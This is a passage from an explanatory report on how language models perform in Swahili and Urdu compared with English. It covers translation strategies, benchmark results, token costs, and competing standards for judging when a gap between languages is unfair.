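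*To Translate or Not to Translate* (Ebing and Glavaš, 2023) compared translation with zero-shot transfer in XLM-R, using languages supported by NLLB, an open translation system. All the training examples were originally in English. The table gives average scores for three Indigenous languages of the Americas, seven languages of Indonesia and 18 of sub-Saharan Africa.

| | Americas, inference | Indonesia, sentiment | Africa, finding names |
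|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | 44.7 | 71.2 | 47.9 |
| Translate-train, with the English originals | 62.4 | 79.7 | 64.1 |
| Translate-test | 52.9 | 80.9 | 54.1 |
| Translate-test, with round-trip training examples | 63.1 | 81.6 | 53.6 |

Translation beat zero-shot transfer on all three tasks, by up to 18 points. The last row adds training examples translated into the target language and back, to make the training text resemble the machine-translated English of the test. This helped most with inference but didn't help with finding names. In that task, a program has to match each translated word to its original, and bad matches may explain why translate-test did so much worse than translate-train. XLM-R had seen no text in most of these languages, which made zero-shot transfer easy to beat.

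Chat models handle more languages, but translation can still help. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on multiple-choice questions about school and professional subjects, both in the original language and after the model had translated them into English.

| Accuracy | Original language | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
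| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% |

The model translated the Swahili questions itself, so it must have understood many that it got wrong when it answered directly. This fits the evidence that models often can't retrieve a fact in one language if they learned it in another. Translation helps even more when the model barely knows the language. *BYOL* reports that GPT-5 did 11.5% better on questions in Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, when a dedicated system translated them into English first.

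Translation also made some answers worse. At least one of DeepSeek's two attempts, direct or translated, was right for 85.3% of the Swahili questions, so only the direct attempt was right for about 6% of all the questions, and only the translated one for about 14%.

GPT-4o did better on maths without translation. *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of tests in African languages, reports that GPT-4o solved 78.8% of school maths problems in Swahili and 68.0% when they were translated into English. Its average over 16 languages was 52.6% without translation and 42.6% with it. One mistranslated quantity can change the answer to a maths problem, and these problems require few facts that the model might know only in English.

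All these knowledge and maths questions were originally written in English, which favours translation because translating them back partly restores the original wording. A question first written in Swahili about a local custom or remedy could lose more in translation. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which translation did worse on questions that depend on culture.

### Reasoning in English or in Swahili

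Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in English whatever the language of the question, so in effect they already translate the question. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gap between languages comes from this translation step by inserting a correct English translation at the start of the model's reasoning.

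Nearly all of the gap between Qwen3-4B's maths scores in English and Swahili came from this small model's difficulty reading Swahili. On a set of easier problems, it solved 96.5% in English but only 29.3% in Swahili. In one Swahili problem, it missed that one of the oranges was bad. Giving it the correct English translation raised its Swahili score to 88.0%, closing 87% of the gap, and a machine translation by GPT-4.1 raised it to 85.3%. On competition problems, the correct translation raised the Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the 53.9% in English.

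Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, found the same weakness in a larger model, QwQ-32B. When it reasoned in English about maths problems, translation mistakes caused 77% of its wrong answers in low-resource languages, compared with 30% in high-resource ones. Another language model judged the cause of each error. Even so, the models they tested generally did better reasoning in English than in the language of the question, especially on harder questions.

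That comparison is unfair to Swahili, because models are trained on far more reasoning in English. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, evened out the amounts by training copies of Qwen3-8B on about 10 billion tokens of worked problems each. Two of the copies were trained on problems with Swahili questions and answers, and differed only in whether the reasoning was in English or Swahili.

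| Score on Swahili questions | Average of five tests | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained entirely in English | 38.0 | 35.9 | 24.8 |
| Swahili questions, English reasoning | 70.5 | 89.7 | 59.7 |
| Swahili questions, Swahili reasoning | 67.0 | 93.2 | 47.7 |
| Swahili reasoning, with English middle layers | 69.1 | 96.1 | 50.3 |

With equal training, reasoning in Swahili lowered scores by only 3.5 points on average. It was better for school maths and much worse for competition problems. The Swahili training data was machine-translated, so better data might narrow the gap further.

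Training in Swahili mattered far more than the language of the reasoning, as the first row shows. Reading Swahili was still a problem after that training. The model that reasoned in Swahili scored 72.4 on the English version of the questions, 5.4 points more than on the Swahili version.

For the last row, the researchers replaced ten middle layers of the Swahili model with those of the English one. The model still reasoned in Swahili, and the swap closed 60% of the gap to English reasoning. In a similar experiment with French, middle layers from the German or Chinese model did not help. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can use in Swahili what it learned from English, and it fits the earlier finding that languages share most in the middle layers.

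Training for Swahili reasoning can also work on a much smaller scale. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) took a 14-billion-parameter model already adapted to African languages and trained it on about 2,300 translated maths problems. They rewarded it for correct answers and for reasoning that resembled a reference solution in Swahili. It solved 79.2% of the Swahili problems in the *IrokoBench* maths test, about the same as GPT-4o's 78.8%, though the two models were given different prompts. In a small comparison, human judges still preferred GPT-4o's answers overall.

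### When to translate

For a small model that reads Swahili badly, translation by a stronger system brings by far the largest improvement. For stronger models, the effect of translation depends on the task. It helped DeepSeek-V3.1 recall knowledge but hurt GPT-4o in maths. None of these experiments compares translation with examples in the prompt for Urdu. DeepSeek gained only 1.3 points from translating Hindi, but it might gain somewhat more from translating Urdu because less text is available in Urdu than in Hindi.

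A system can also decide question by question whether to translate. Kang and colleagues trained a detector to recognise when Qwen3-4B had misunderstood a question, and translated only those questions. Across ten languages, translating just 19% of the questions raised average accuracy on the easier maths problems from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% from translating all of them. But in Swahili the detector flagged 86% of questions, so it avoided little translation. Wu and colleagues trained a program to choose between DeepSeek's direct and translated answers. In Swahili this scored only 0.6 points higher than always translating, and DeepSeek had to answer every question twice.

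The clinic may have reason to prefer Swahili reasoning even if it scores a few points lower. If the system marks a message as routine, a nurse who reads only Swahili can read the reasoning and check whether it leaves out a symptom.

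## What Swahili and Urdu speakers get from current systems

On translated multiple-choice questions, the strongest commercial models now do almost as well in Swahili as in English. Smaller models and most openly available ones still do much worse. Even strong models are weaker on subjects that matter mainly to a language's own speakers, such as Urdu literature.

### Translated exam questions

Most published comparisons use MMLU, a large set of four-option questions in English about school and professional subjects, or a translation of it. Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives each Claude model's scores in other languages as percentages of its English score. The table's rows for 2024 and 2025 come from an older edition of the page. Neither edition lists Urdu, so the table shows Hindi as the nearest substitute. It also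 shows Yoruba, a Nigerian language with much less text online than Swahili.

| Score as a percentage of English | Year | Swahili | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (small) | 2024 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 46.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 83.9 | 89.3 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 89.5 | 96.7 | 78.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 2026 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 87.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.5 |

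Some of the improvement may come from changes in the test. The older scores are for a 15-language version, and the newer ones are for Global-MMLU with the models set to reason for as long as they can. But the small model's Yoruba score rose from under half of its English score to 87% of it, probably too large a change for the test alone to explain.

Expressing scores as a percentage of the English score can make a weak model look better than it is, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. Anthropic also published the actual scores of the two 2024 models. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 81.5% in English and 37.6% in Yoruba, which are 56.5 and 12.6 points above guessing. Its Yoruba score was 46% of its English score, but 22% when the points expected from guessing are subtracted from both.

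For strong models, comparing error rates is more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 9.9% of the questions wrong in English, 24.4% in Swahili and 41.5% in Yoruba, so Swahili speakers met about two and a half times as many errors as English speakers. The page gives no actual scores for the 2026 models. If Fable 5.2 scored 95% in English, it would make about 15% more errors in Swahili than in English. If Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, it would make about 54% more in Swahili and more than twice as many in Yoruba. The Tanzanian clinic would still notice a difference if it chose the small model to save money.

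### Changes since 2023

OpenAI tested four of its older models on science questions from ARC-Easy, an English test, and on translations of those questions into African languages. Each language had about 520 questions.

| Accuracy | Year | English | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 80.3% | 62.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 89.7% | 83.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o mini (small) | 2024 | 93.9% | 76.9% | 43.8% |
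| GPT-4o | 2024 | 94.8% | 86.5% | 65.8% |

Most of the improvement in Swahili came between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, when the gap with English fell from 18 points to 6. The gap was 8 points for GPT-4o, but a 2-point change on this many questions could easily be chance. In Yoruba, GPT-4 was barely better than guessing, and GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as GPT-4. So the gap narrowed earlier in Swahili, which has more text, than in Yoruba.

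The table also shows that GPT-4o mini, the smaller model, scored only 0.9 points lower than GPT-4o in English, but 9.6 points lower in Swahili and 22.0 points lower in Yoruba. A developer who tested both models only in English would see almost no reason to pay for the larger one. We would expect the wider gaps in Swahili and Yoruba if languages compete for a model's capacity, as they do in pretraining.

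### Open models and different kinds of task

Open models have had wider gaps than commercial ones. The research note *30-point English-Swahili performance gap with clear language family hierarchy* (2026) quotes results from MMLU-ProX, a translated version of a harder test. The best model there, the open Qwen2.5-72B, scored 70.3% in English and 40.1% in Swahili.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores on a reading comprehension test across regions of the world. The open Gemma 3 27B averaged 90.3% in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe, 78.6% in those of South Asia and 60.6% in those of Africa. The commercial GPT-4o averaged 87.2%, 84.7% and 77.0%. The gap between Europe and Africa was about 30 points for Gemma and 10 for GPT-4o, although Gemma did slightly better in the European languages.

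They also report results on AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven tasks in English and 14 African languages, including Swahili. The table compares a commercial model and an open one, both from 2025.

| Score | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African average | Gemma 3 27B, English | Gemma 3 27B, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 55.2 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 74.2 |
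| Inference (as in XNLI) | 88.5 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 51.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 93.4 | 62.4 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 71.4 | 60.2 | 74.2 | 44.4 |
| Maths problems | 82.4 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 47.5 |
| Translation into the language | 73.1 | 47.3 | 68.9 | 33.1 |

GPT-4.1 was only 3 to 5 points worse in the African languages at sorting texts and recognising what a user wants, the tasks closest to the clinic's message sorter. It was more than 20 points worse at inference, maths and translation. Gemma's gap was wider on every task except inference, where it did poorly even in English. The averages include languages with very little text, such as Wolof, so scores in Swahili were probably higher.

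Translation is the only task in the table that requires a model to write in the language at any length. Its scores measure how many characters and words a translation shares with a human one. This overlap is easier to achieve in some languages than in others, so the 26-point gap for GPT-4.1 is hard to interpret. But multiple-choice tests don't measure writing at all, and a model could choose the right answer to a Swahili question about fever and still write clumsy or confusing advice. They also don't measure speech, which many of the clinic's patients might prefer to typing.

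A narrow gap between English and African languages can mean that a model does poorly in both. Lugha-Llama, which Buzaaba and colleagues trained on African languages, had an average gap of 10 points, compared with 14 for GPT-4.1. But it averaged only 21.0 in the African languages and 31.3 in English, perhaps because it hadn't learned to follow instructions. Llama 4 scored 11.2% on the English knowledge questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong format.

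### Why independent results are older and less certain

The most current evidence about a model tends to come from the company that sells it. The newest independent results in this report for African languages are for models from 2025, whereas Anthropic's figures include its latest models. The cost of testing may explain part of the delay. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Masakhane, a research community for African languages, ran AfroBench on time-limited computing credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI. Masakhane made AfroBench-Lite so that others could run the test more cheaply. *IrokoBench* depended on five short-term sources of support, including credits from OpenAI and Oracle.

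Small test sets also make scores less reliable. In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) scored two models on random subsets of 50 to 500 questions from *IrokoBench*'s version of XNLI. Swahili scores stopped changing by more than half a point once the subsets reached 300 questions for one model and 450 for the other. The researchers recommend at least 300 questions.

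They also conclude that small subsets overstate how good a model is. That is unlikely to be a general rule, because a random subset should be too hard about as often as it is too easy. Their average scores may have fallen with larger subsets only because they drew too few small ones. Even with 300 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, by the same formula as for XNLI, so many differences between models on these tests mean very little.

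### Questions written in Urdu

The best recent evidence for Urdu comes from *UrduMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 models on 26,389 multiple-choice questions originally written in Urdu. The questions came from Pakistani school exams and Urdu exam-preparation websites. The table shows some of the results with instructions in Urdu. The humanities questions cover Urdu literature, the Urdu language, Islamic studies and related subjects.

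| Accuracy in Urdu | Science and maths | Social sciences | Humanities | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.8% | 92.3% | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 89.5% | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 87.6% | 72.9% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 97.4% | 88.8% | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 93.9% | 82.1% | 63.4% | 76.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B (open, small) | 51.8% | 48.8% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
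| Llama 3.1 8B (open, small) | 46.5% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 43.9% |

The best open model matched the commercial ones in science and maths but was 18 points behind Gemini in the humanities. The newest and largest models may do better, since the researchers tested mostly cheaper commercial models available by May 2026.

A model that scores 97% on physics and maths questions in Urdu clearly handles Urdu well, so its lower humanities scores probably reflect missing knowledge, although literary Urdu is also harder to read than a maths problem. This fits Oji and colleagues' finding that local facts transferred worst from English to Persian.

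Tabassum and colleagues point out that the humanities questions may also be harder or have more wrong answers in the key. The exam papers came without answers, so pairs of annotators supplied them, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both agreed. No matching set of English questions exists, so the results can't show how much better the models would do on questions about the same poems in English.

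Adding five example questions and answers to the prompt raised four small models' scores by only about 2.5 points on average.

More surprisingly, Qalb and Alif, which developers had adapted to Urdu from Llama 3.1 8B, scored lower than Llama itself when given English instructions (34.8% and 34.6%, against 43.4%). Yet Qalb had scored far higher than Llama on the Urdu tasks its developers chose. Formatting mistakes can't explain Qalb's low score, because all its answers to the English instructions were readable. Further training may have improved Qalb's performance on the kinds of tasks its developers tested while overwriting some of Llama's knowledge. For a developer choosing an Urdu model, high scores on a few tasks are weak evidence of broad knowledge.

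### What a translated test leaves out

A translated test measures whether a model can use knowledge found mostly in English text to answer questions in Swahili. That is the right measure of cross-lingual transfer, but a poor measure of how useful the model is to a Swahili speaker. For example, a perfect Swahili translation of an American exam question about how the United States Senate approves a treaty still tests knowledge of American government, not whether the model can explain how a district council works in Tanzania.

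*UrduMMLU* shows how translated tests can mislead. Nine of its subjects, including physics, economics and geography, also appear in the Urdu version of MMLU-ProX. In those subjects, Gemma 4 31B scored 91.5% on the Urdu questions and 83.5% on the translated ones. The translated test looks harder, but it leaves out Urdu literature and Islamic studies, so a developer who relied on it would not see that the model scores 63% in the humanities.

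The 8-point difference doesn't measure the effect of translation, because Tabassum and colleagues had no matched pairs of questions and the translated ones were nearly three times as long. In maths the difference was 25 points, probably because MMLU-ProX has much harder problems than Pakistani school exams.

Global-MMLU separates questions that depend on a particular culture from those that don't. If a model's score falls mainly on the culturally dependent questions, missing knowledge is a more likely cause than poor Swahili. But the questions come from an American test, and separating them doesn't add the missing ones about Tanzania or Pakistan. Anthropic's table gives only the overall score for each language.

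Anthropic does use two tests that rely less on translation. Its June 2026 system card, a report published with a new model, describes INCLUDE, a set of questions from regional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The difference is small, but the tests cover different languages and questions, and an average can hide a large gap in one language. The other test, MILU, covers Indian subjects in English and ten Indian languages, but not Urdu or Swahili. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on it.

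### The price of extra tokens

Developers usually pay for commercial models by the token. *Behold Mythos!* lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Suppose the Tanzanian clinic sends the model 10,000 messages a month. Each prompt has 400 tokens of instructions in English and a patient's message that would take 80 tokens in English. The reply would take 150. If Swahili needs r times as many tokens as English, the cost of one message in dollars is:

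((400 + 80r) × 10 + 150r × 50) / 1,000,000

The next table gives the monthly bill for several values of r. The last two columns add the charge for written reasoning that would take 1,000 tokens in English, billed as output. The values of r are illustrative, because r varies with the tokeniser and the text.

| Tokens compared with English | No written reasoning | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
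|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $123 | $623 | $623 |
| 1.5 times | $165 | $665 | $915 |
| 2 times | $206 | $706 | $1,206 |
| 3 times | $289 | $789 | $1,789 |

If Swahili takes twice as many tokens as English, the bill rises by 67% when the model doesn't reason, because the instructions are still in English and cost the same. When the model reasons in English, the bill rises by 13%, because most of it is for the English reasoning. When it reasons in Swahili, the bill nearly doubles. A clinic that wants its nurses to be able to check the reasoning in Swahili would therefore pay considerably more. Cheaper models would lower the bills but not change these percentages, as long as output still cost five times as much as input. The same calculations apply to Urdu.

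When a language needs more tokens to say the same thing, less text also fits in the prompt. If a set of health leaflets takes 100,000 tokens in English and 200,000 in Swahili, the whole English set would fit within a model's 150,000-token limit, but only three quarters of the Swahili set would.

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax*, note that doubling the number of tokens quadruples part of a language model's computation, so on long texts the provider's costs can rise faster than the customer's bill. They also argue that splitting words into more tokens makes models less accurate in African languages. That is plausible, but languages whose words split into many tokens usually also have less training text, which would itself lower accuracy.

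### Safety testing

Test scores and prices don't show whether a model follows its safety rules equally well in every language. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise to test this, with Kenya among the other participants, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering five kinds of harm in ten languages, including Swahili but not Urdu. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that protections can be weaker in some languages than in others.

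Most African languages are far from having tests of this kind. Azime and colleagues sorted African languages by how ready they are to be included in safety benchmarks, using the available text, test scores, national AI policies and numbers of speakers. Only 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages ranked above the lowest category, which is for languages that still need basic support such as data.

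## When a gap between languages is unfair

Suppose the Tanzanian clinic's message sorter is right 95% of the time in English and 90% of the time in Swahili. One person may call this unfair because the sorter makes errors twice as often in Swahili. Another may think it acceptable because the sorter still misses fewer urgent messages than an overworked nurse would. They are applying different standards, which can lead them to prefer different models.

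### Four standards

- **Equal accuracy** means that a system is right as often in Swahili as in English.
- **Equal cost for equal use** means that the same task costs the same in both languages.
- **A minimum level** means that a system must reach a set accuracy in a language before anyone relies on it there for something important, such as medical advice.
- **Benefit in proportion to speakers** means that an improvement counts for more when it reaches more people.

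A developer could achieve equal accuracy just by making the English system worse. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, add that requiring near-equal scores could mean choosing a model that is worse overall, because the amount of data varies so much between languages. They prefer to choose the model whose lowest score in any language is highest, a rule based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. This rule gives no credit for making English worse, but it compares models only on their lowest scores. A model that did one point better in the worst-served language would be chosen even if it did ten points worse in Swahili and Urdu, as long as neither became the new lowest.

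On one view, a gap is unfair if a language suffers for being unlike English, but acceptable if it reflects the work people have put into creating data. But that work depends on money, and individual speakers, such as a patient in rural Tanzania, control neither. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

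The equal-cost standard has a similar problem to equal accuracy, because it compares each language with English. In one experiment, *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) enlarged a tokeniser's vocabulary from 16,000 entries to 256,000. English text then needed 24.2% fewer tokens and Hindi text 5.6% fewer, so Hindi went from needing 2.57 times as many tokens as English to 3.20 times as many. At a fixed price per token, Hindi speakers would pay slightly less, but the gap in cost would widen.

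When errors can do serious harm, the easiest standard to defend is a minimum level of performance in every language. If the sorter marks a Swahili message about heavy bleeding as routine, the patient is in danger however well the sorter works in English. But someone has to set the minimum, and the right level depends on what would happen without the sorter. A sorter that is too unreliable for a clinic with enough nurses might still be an improvement where nobody reads the messages until the next day.

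### Weighting languages by their speakers

Blasi and colleagues turned the idea of benefit in proportion to speakers into a measure. They first define the utility of a system in a language:

u = performance in the language / best possible performance

On XNLI, the best possible performance is 100%, so utility is simply accuracy. They then give each language a demand weight:

d = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

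Here n is the number of speakers of a language, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much n affects the language's weight. The weight is proportional to n when τ is 1 and the same for every language when τ is 0. The overall score, M, is the sum of d × u over all the languages.

The table shows this calculation for English, Urdu, Swahili and an invented language with a million speakers. The first three utilities are the XNLI scores that Agrawal and colleagues reported for an XLM-R model trained on English examples. The fourth utility, 40%, is also invented.

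| | Speakers | Utility | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.5 | Weight, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,520 million | 0.893 | 81.5% | 59.5% | 25% |
| Urdu | 246 million | 0.740 | 13.2% | 23.9% | 25% |
| Swahili | 97 million | 0.727 | 5.2% | 15.0% | 25% |
| Small language | 1 million | 0.400 | 0.05% | 1.5% | 25% |
| Overall score M | | | 0.864 | 0.824 | 0.690 |

When τ is 1, a one-point gain in English counts as much as a gain of nearly 16 points in Swahili. Although English is already the best served, making the system perfect in English would raise M by 0.087, compared with 0.034 for Urdu and 0.014 for Swahili. When τ is 0, the small language has the largest possible gain, 0.15, and English has the smallest.

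Blasi and colleagues found the same pattern with real data. When they counted only speakers, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish were near the top of the list for improvement. Balancing speaker numbers against equal treatment of each language favoured widely spoken but badly served languages, including Urdu.

The measure gives random guessing on XNLI a utility of 0.33, so most of the small language's 0.40 is of no use to its speakers. It also treats speakers as equally in need, though many Swahili speakers can switch to English and others can't. It usually gives a language one score for all its speakers, but when Blasi and colleagues looked at spoken questions in different varieties of Swahili, utility was about 10% lower for coastal speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

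### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose a developer can replace the current model with either of two others. All the figures for the two new models are invented.

| | Current model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.3% | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Urdu | 74.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Swahili | 72.7% | 69.7% | 75.7% |
| Small language | 40.0% | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| Average weighted by speakers | 86.4% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
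| Plain average | 69.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |

Model A raises the weighted average by 2.3 points while lowering the scores for Swahili and the small language. An unweighted average shows this loss, but it can still rise when the score for the worst-served language falls, if other languages gain enough.

One argument for model A is that it would give the fewest wrong answers in total if every speaker asked one question. A developer who prefers model B has to argue that errors matter more to people who already get more of them, or who have fewer alternatives. Developers make this choice whenever they decide how often to sample each language in pretraining.

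In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) propose reporting the average score alongside the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every language has the same score and approaches 1 when only one language scores above 0. They applied it to English and 22 official languages of India, including Urdu. On XNLI, the average score rose from 74.1% with one model to 78.7% with another, but the Gini coefficient stayed at 0.88. They took this as a sign that better averages may only be making the "rich richer".

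Their figures can't show that. Only three of the 23 languages had an XNLI test, and the other 20 counted as zero. Even if the three had identical scores, the Gini coefficient would be 20/23, or 0.87. For question answering, with four languages tested, it would be 0.83, which is exactly what they report. The coefficient is high because most of these languages had no test, and a better model can't change that. *GlobalBench* (2023) has since adopted the Gini coefficient and the utility measure to track progress across languages.

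### Health advice, asylum and schools

Most of the evidence on health, legal translation and schooling shows a risk of harm rather than actual harm. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) cites the foundation's warning that if a pregnant woman in Malawi says her "water has broken", a model could translate this as saying she had "thrown away water". Such an error could delay treatment, but the foundation describes it as a possibility.

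An asylum interview or a court hearing carries a similar risk, because a decision may depend on the exact wording of a statement. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by translating text through a sequence of languages and back to the original. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on high-resource sequences, 89.9 on medium-resource ones and 75.4 on those with low-resource African and South American languages. The next-best model scored only 43.7 on the low-resource sequences. Errors can build up over several translations, so a single translation may be better than these scores suggest. Still, a court that chose a model for its results in European languages could end up with one that translates an African language very poorly.

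*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models have the knowledge needed to help teach young children to read, with 137 questions in English and 135 in Swahili. Scores ranged from about 10% to above 90%. For any pass mark, fewer models passed in Swahili than in English. The models cheap and small enough to run offline in a poor school did worst. This is a failure by the minimum standard, however well the most expensive models score. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether any child learned less.

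### Moderation of Swahili posts

There is more direct evidence of harm on social media, where companies already use automated systems and human moderators to judge Swahili posts. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, surveyed 143 frequent users in Kenya and Tanzania and interviewed 23 moderators, content creators and digital rights advocates. (Kiswahili is the Swahili name for the language.)

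One Tanzanian creator reported a Facebook account that was impersonating a relative, but it was still there a month later. The creator then emailed someone at Meta, Facebook's owner, and the account disappeared in under two hours. About 46% of survey participants who had reported a post said the platform had acted on it.

Elswah also found that companies in Nairobi hired only Kenyans to moderate Swahili posts from across East Africa. The word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator could misjudge a harmless Tanzanian post. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead hires moderators from each Swahili-speaking country to review that country's posts.

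These accounts show that moderation failed some people, but they don't show that it fails Swahili speakers more often than English speakers. The survey had no English comparison group, and some of the failures came from staffing rather than language models. An earlier test suggests that the problem isn't confined to Swahili. *Kenya* (2022), a statement from the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, cites a finding by the campaign group Global Witness that Facebook's systems failed to detect hate speech in advertisements in both Swahili and English. Failing in both languages would be fair by the equal-accuracy standard, but it was unacceptable by any reasonable minimum standard.

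### Whether people use AI less

If models work badly in a language, its speakers may use them less. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 countries and economies. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language was low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

Much of that difference comes from poverty and poor infrastructure. After the researchers adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and age, a gap of 2.1 percentage points remained. They call this a shortfall of about 20%, because 2.1 is 21% of the 10% who use AI in these countries. Measured against the 12.1% they would expect without the language barrier, the shortfall is 17%.

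The estimate is quite uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 4% to 38%, and two of the four methods gave intervals that just include zero. The estimate is also not adjusted for literacy or education, which could affect both the use of AI and how much text a language has.

Sorting countries by language is difficult too. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language. They class Tanzania and Pakistan as low-resource but Kenya as high-resource, although Swahili is widely spoken in Kenya. They also class Indonesia as low-resource, although they list Indonesian as a mid-resource language. A language barrier to using AI is plausible, and the results are consistent with it, but the 20% figure is a rough estimate.

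Better models would not remove the other barriers. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says countries need affordable internet connections, local data, digital skills and computing power to benefit fully from AI.

### Transfer or local data

People who agree that a gap is unfair can still disagree about how to close it. The argument for relying on transfer is mainly about the cost of collecting text in each language. Khanuja and colleagues think that equally good collections of raw text would help, but that nobody can build them for 6,500 languages in the near future. For most of these languages, the choice may be between a model that relies heavily on transfer from English and no useful model at all.

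Misra and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, calling new datasets "the only solution" and seeing no technical workaround for missing data. That claim is too strong, because Anthropic's newest model does almost as well in Yoruba as in English on translated exam questions, although Yoruba has far less text. But some data in the language is still necessary, and many languages have much less than Yoruba.

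Another criticism of transfer is that models which learn mostly from English can bring unsuitable values and assumptions into other languages. A moderation system could, for example, judge a Tanzanian joke by American norms. Elswah bases this warning on earlier research and didn't test a model for it. There is better evidence that English text lacks much of the local knowledge people need, such as knowledge of Urdu literature.

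Local data can have the same weakness. In a discussion with Elswah, ten researchers who work on Swahili described labelling data as expensive. Some relied on students or friends, and others used ChatGPT, whose labels may carry over the assumptions that a local dataset is supposed to correct.

It is harder to show that transfer draws money and attention away from local data work. A funder who believes English data is enough has less reason to pay for Swahili data, but that doesn't prove funders behave this way. Researchers had weak incentives to cover more languages regardless of transfer. Blasi and colleagues found that papers that did so did not attract more citations.

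The two approaches also work well together. Khanuja and colleagues trained models to find names in text, using either 10,000 English examples or 1,000 examples split evenly between seven languages, including Hindi and Urdu. They tested the models in ten languages. The table gives the average score, weighted by each language's number of speakers. MuRIL is a model built for Indian languages.

| | 10,000 English examples | 1,000 examples in seven languages |
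|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| MuRIL | 70.5 | 74.1 |

Training on a tenth of the data gave better results when that data included local languages. Both models still relied on transfer, because three of the ten test languages had no labelled examples. This suggests that a modest number of labelled Swahili messages is worth paying for, even if the clinic already has thousands in English.

Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, reach a similar conclusion from Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. Models still confuse it with German, even though its close relation to German, Latin alphabet and strong government support should make it an easy case for transfer. Much of the data scraped from the web is also useless. In one large set of English–Luxembourgish sentence pairs, more than 99% of the supposed Luxembourgish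 was in some other language, and in another set 21% was. The researchers built better collections from local news sites by using their knowledge of how those sites publish articles.

High-resource languages still helped when the data was good. Prompts whose examples paired English, French or German instructions with Luxembourgish answers worked better than prompts entirely in Luxembourgish. Swahili has no close high-resource relative, as Luxembourgish has in German, so it probably needs even more of its own data to get the same benefit.

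### Consent and ownership

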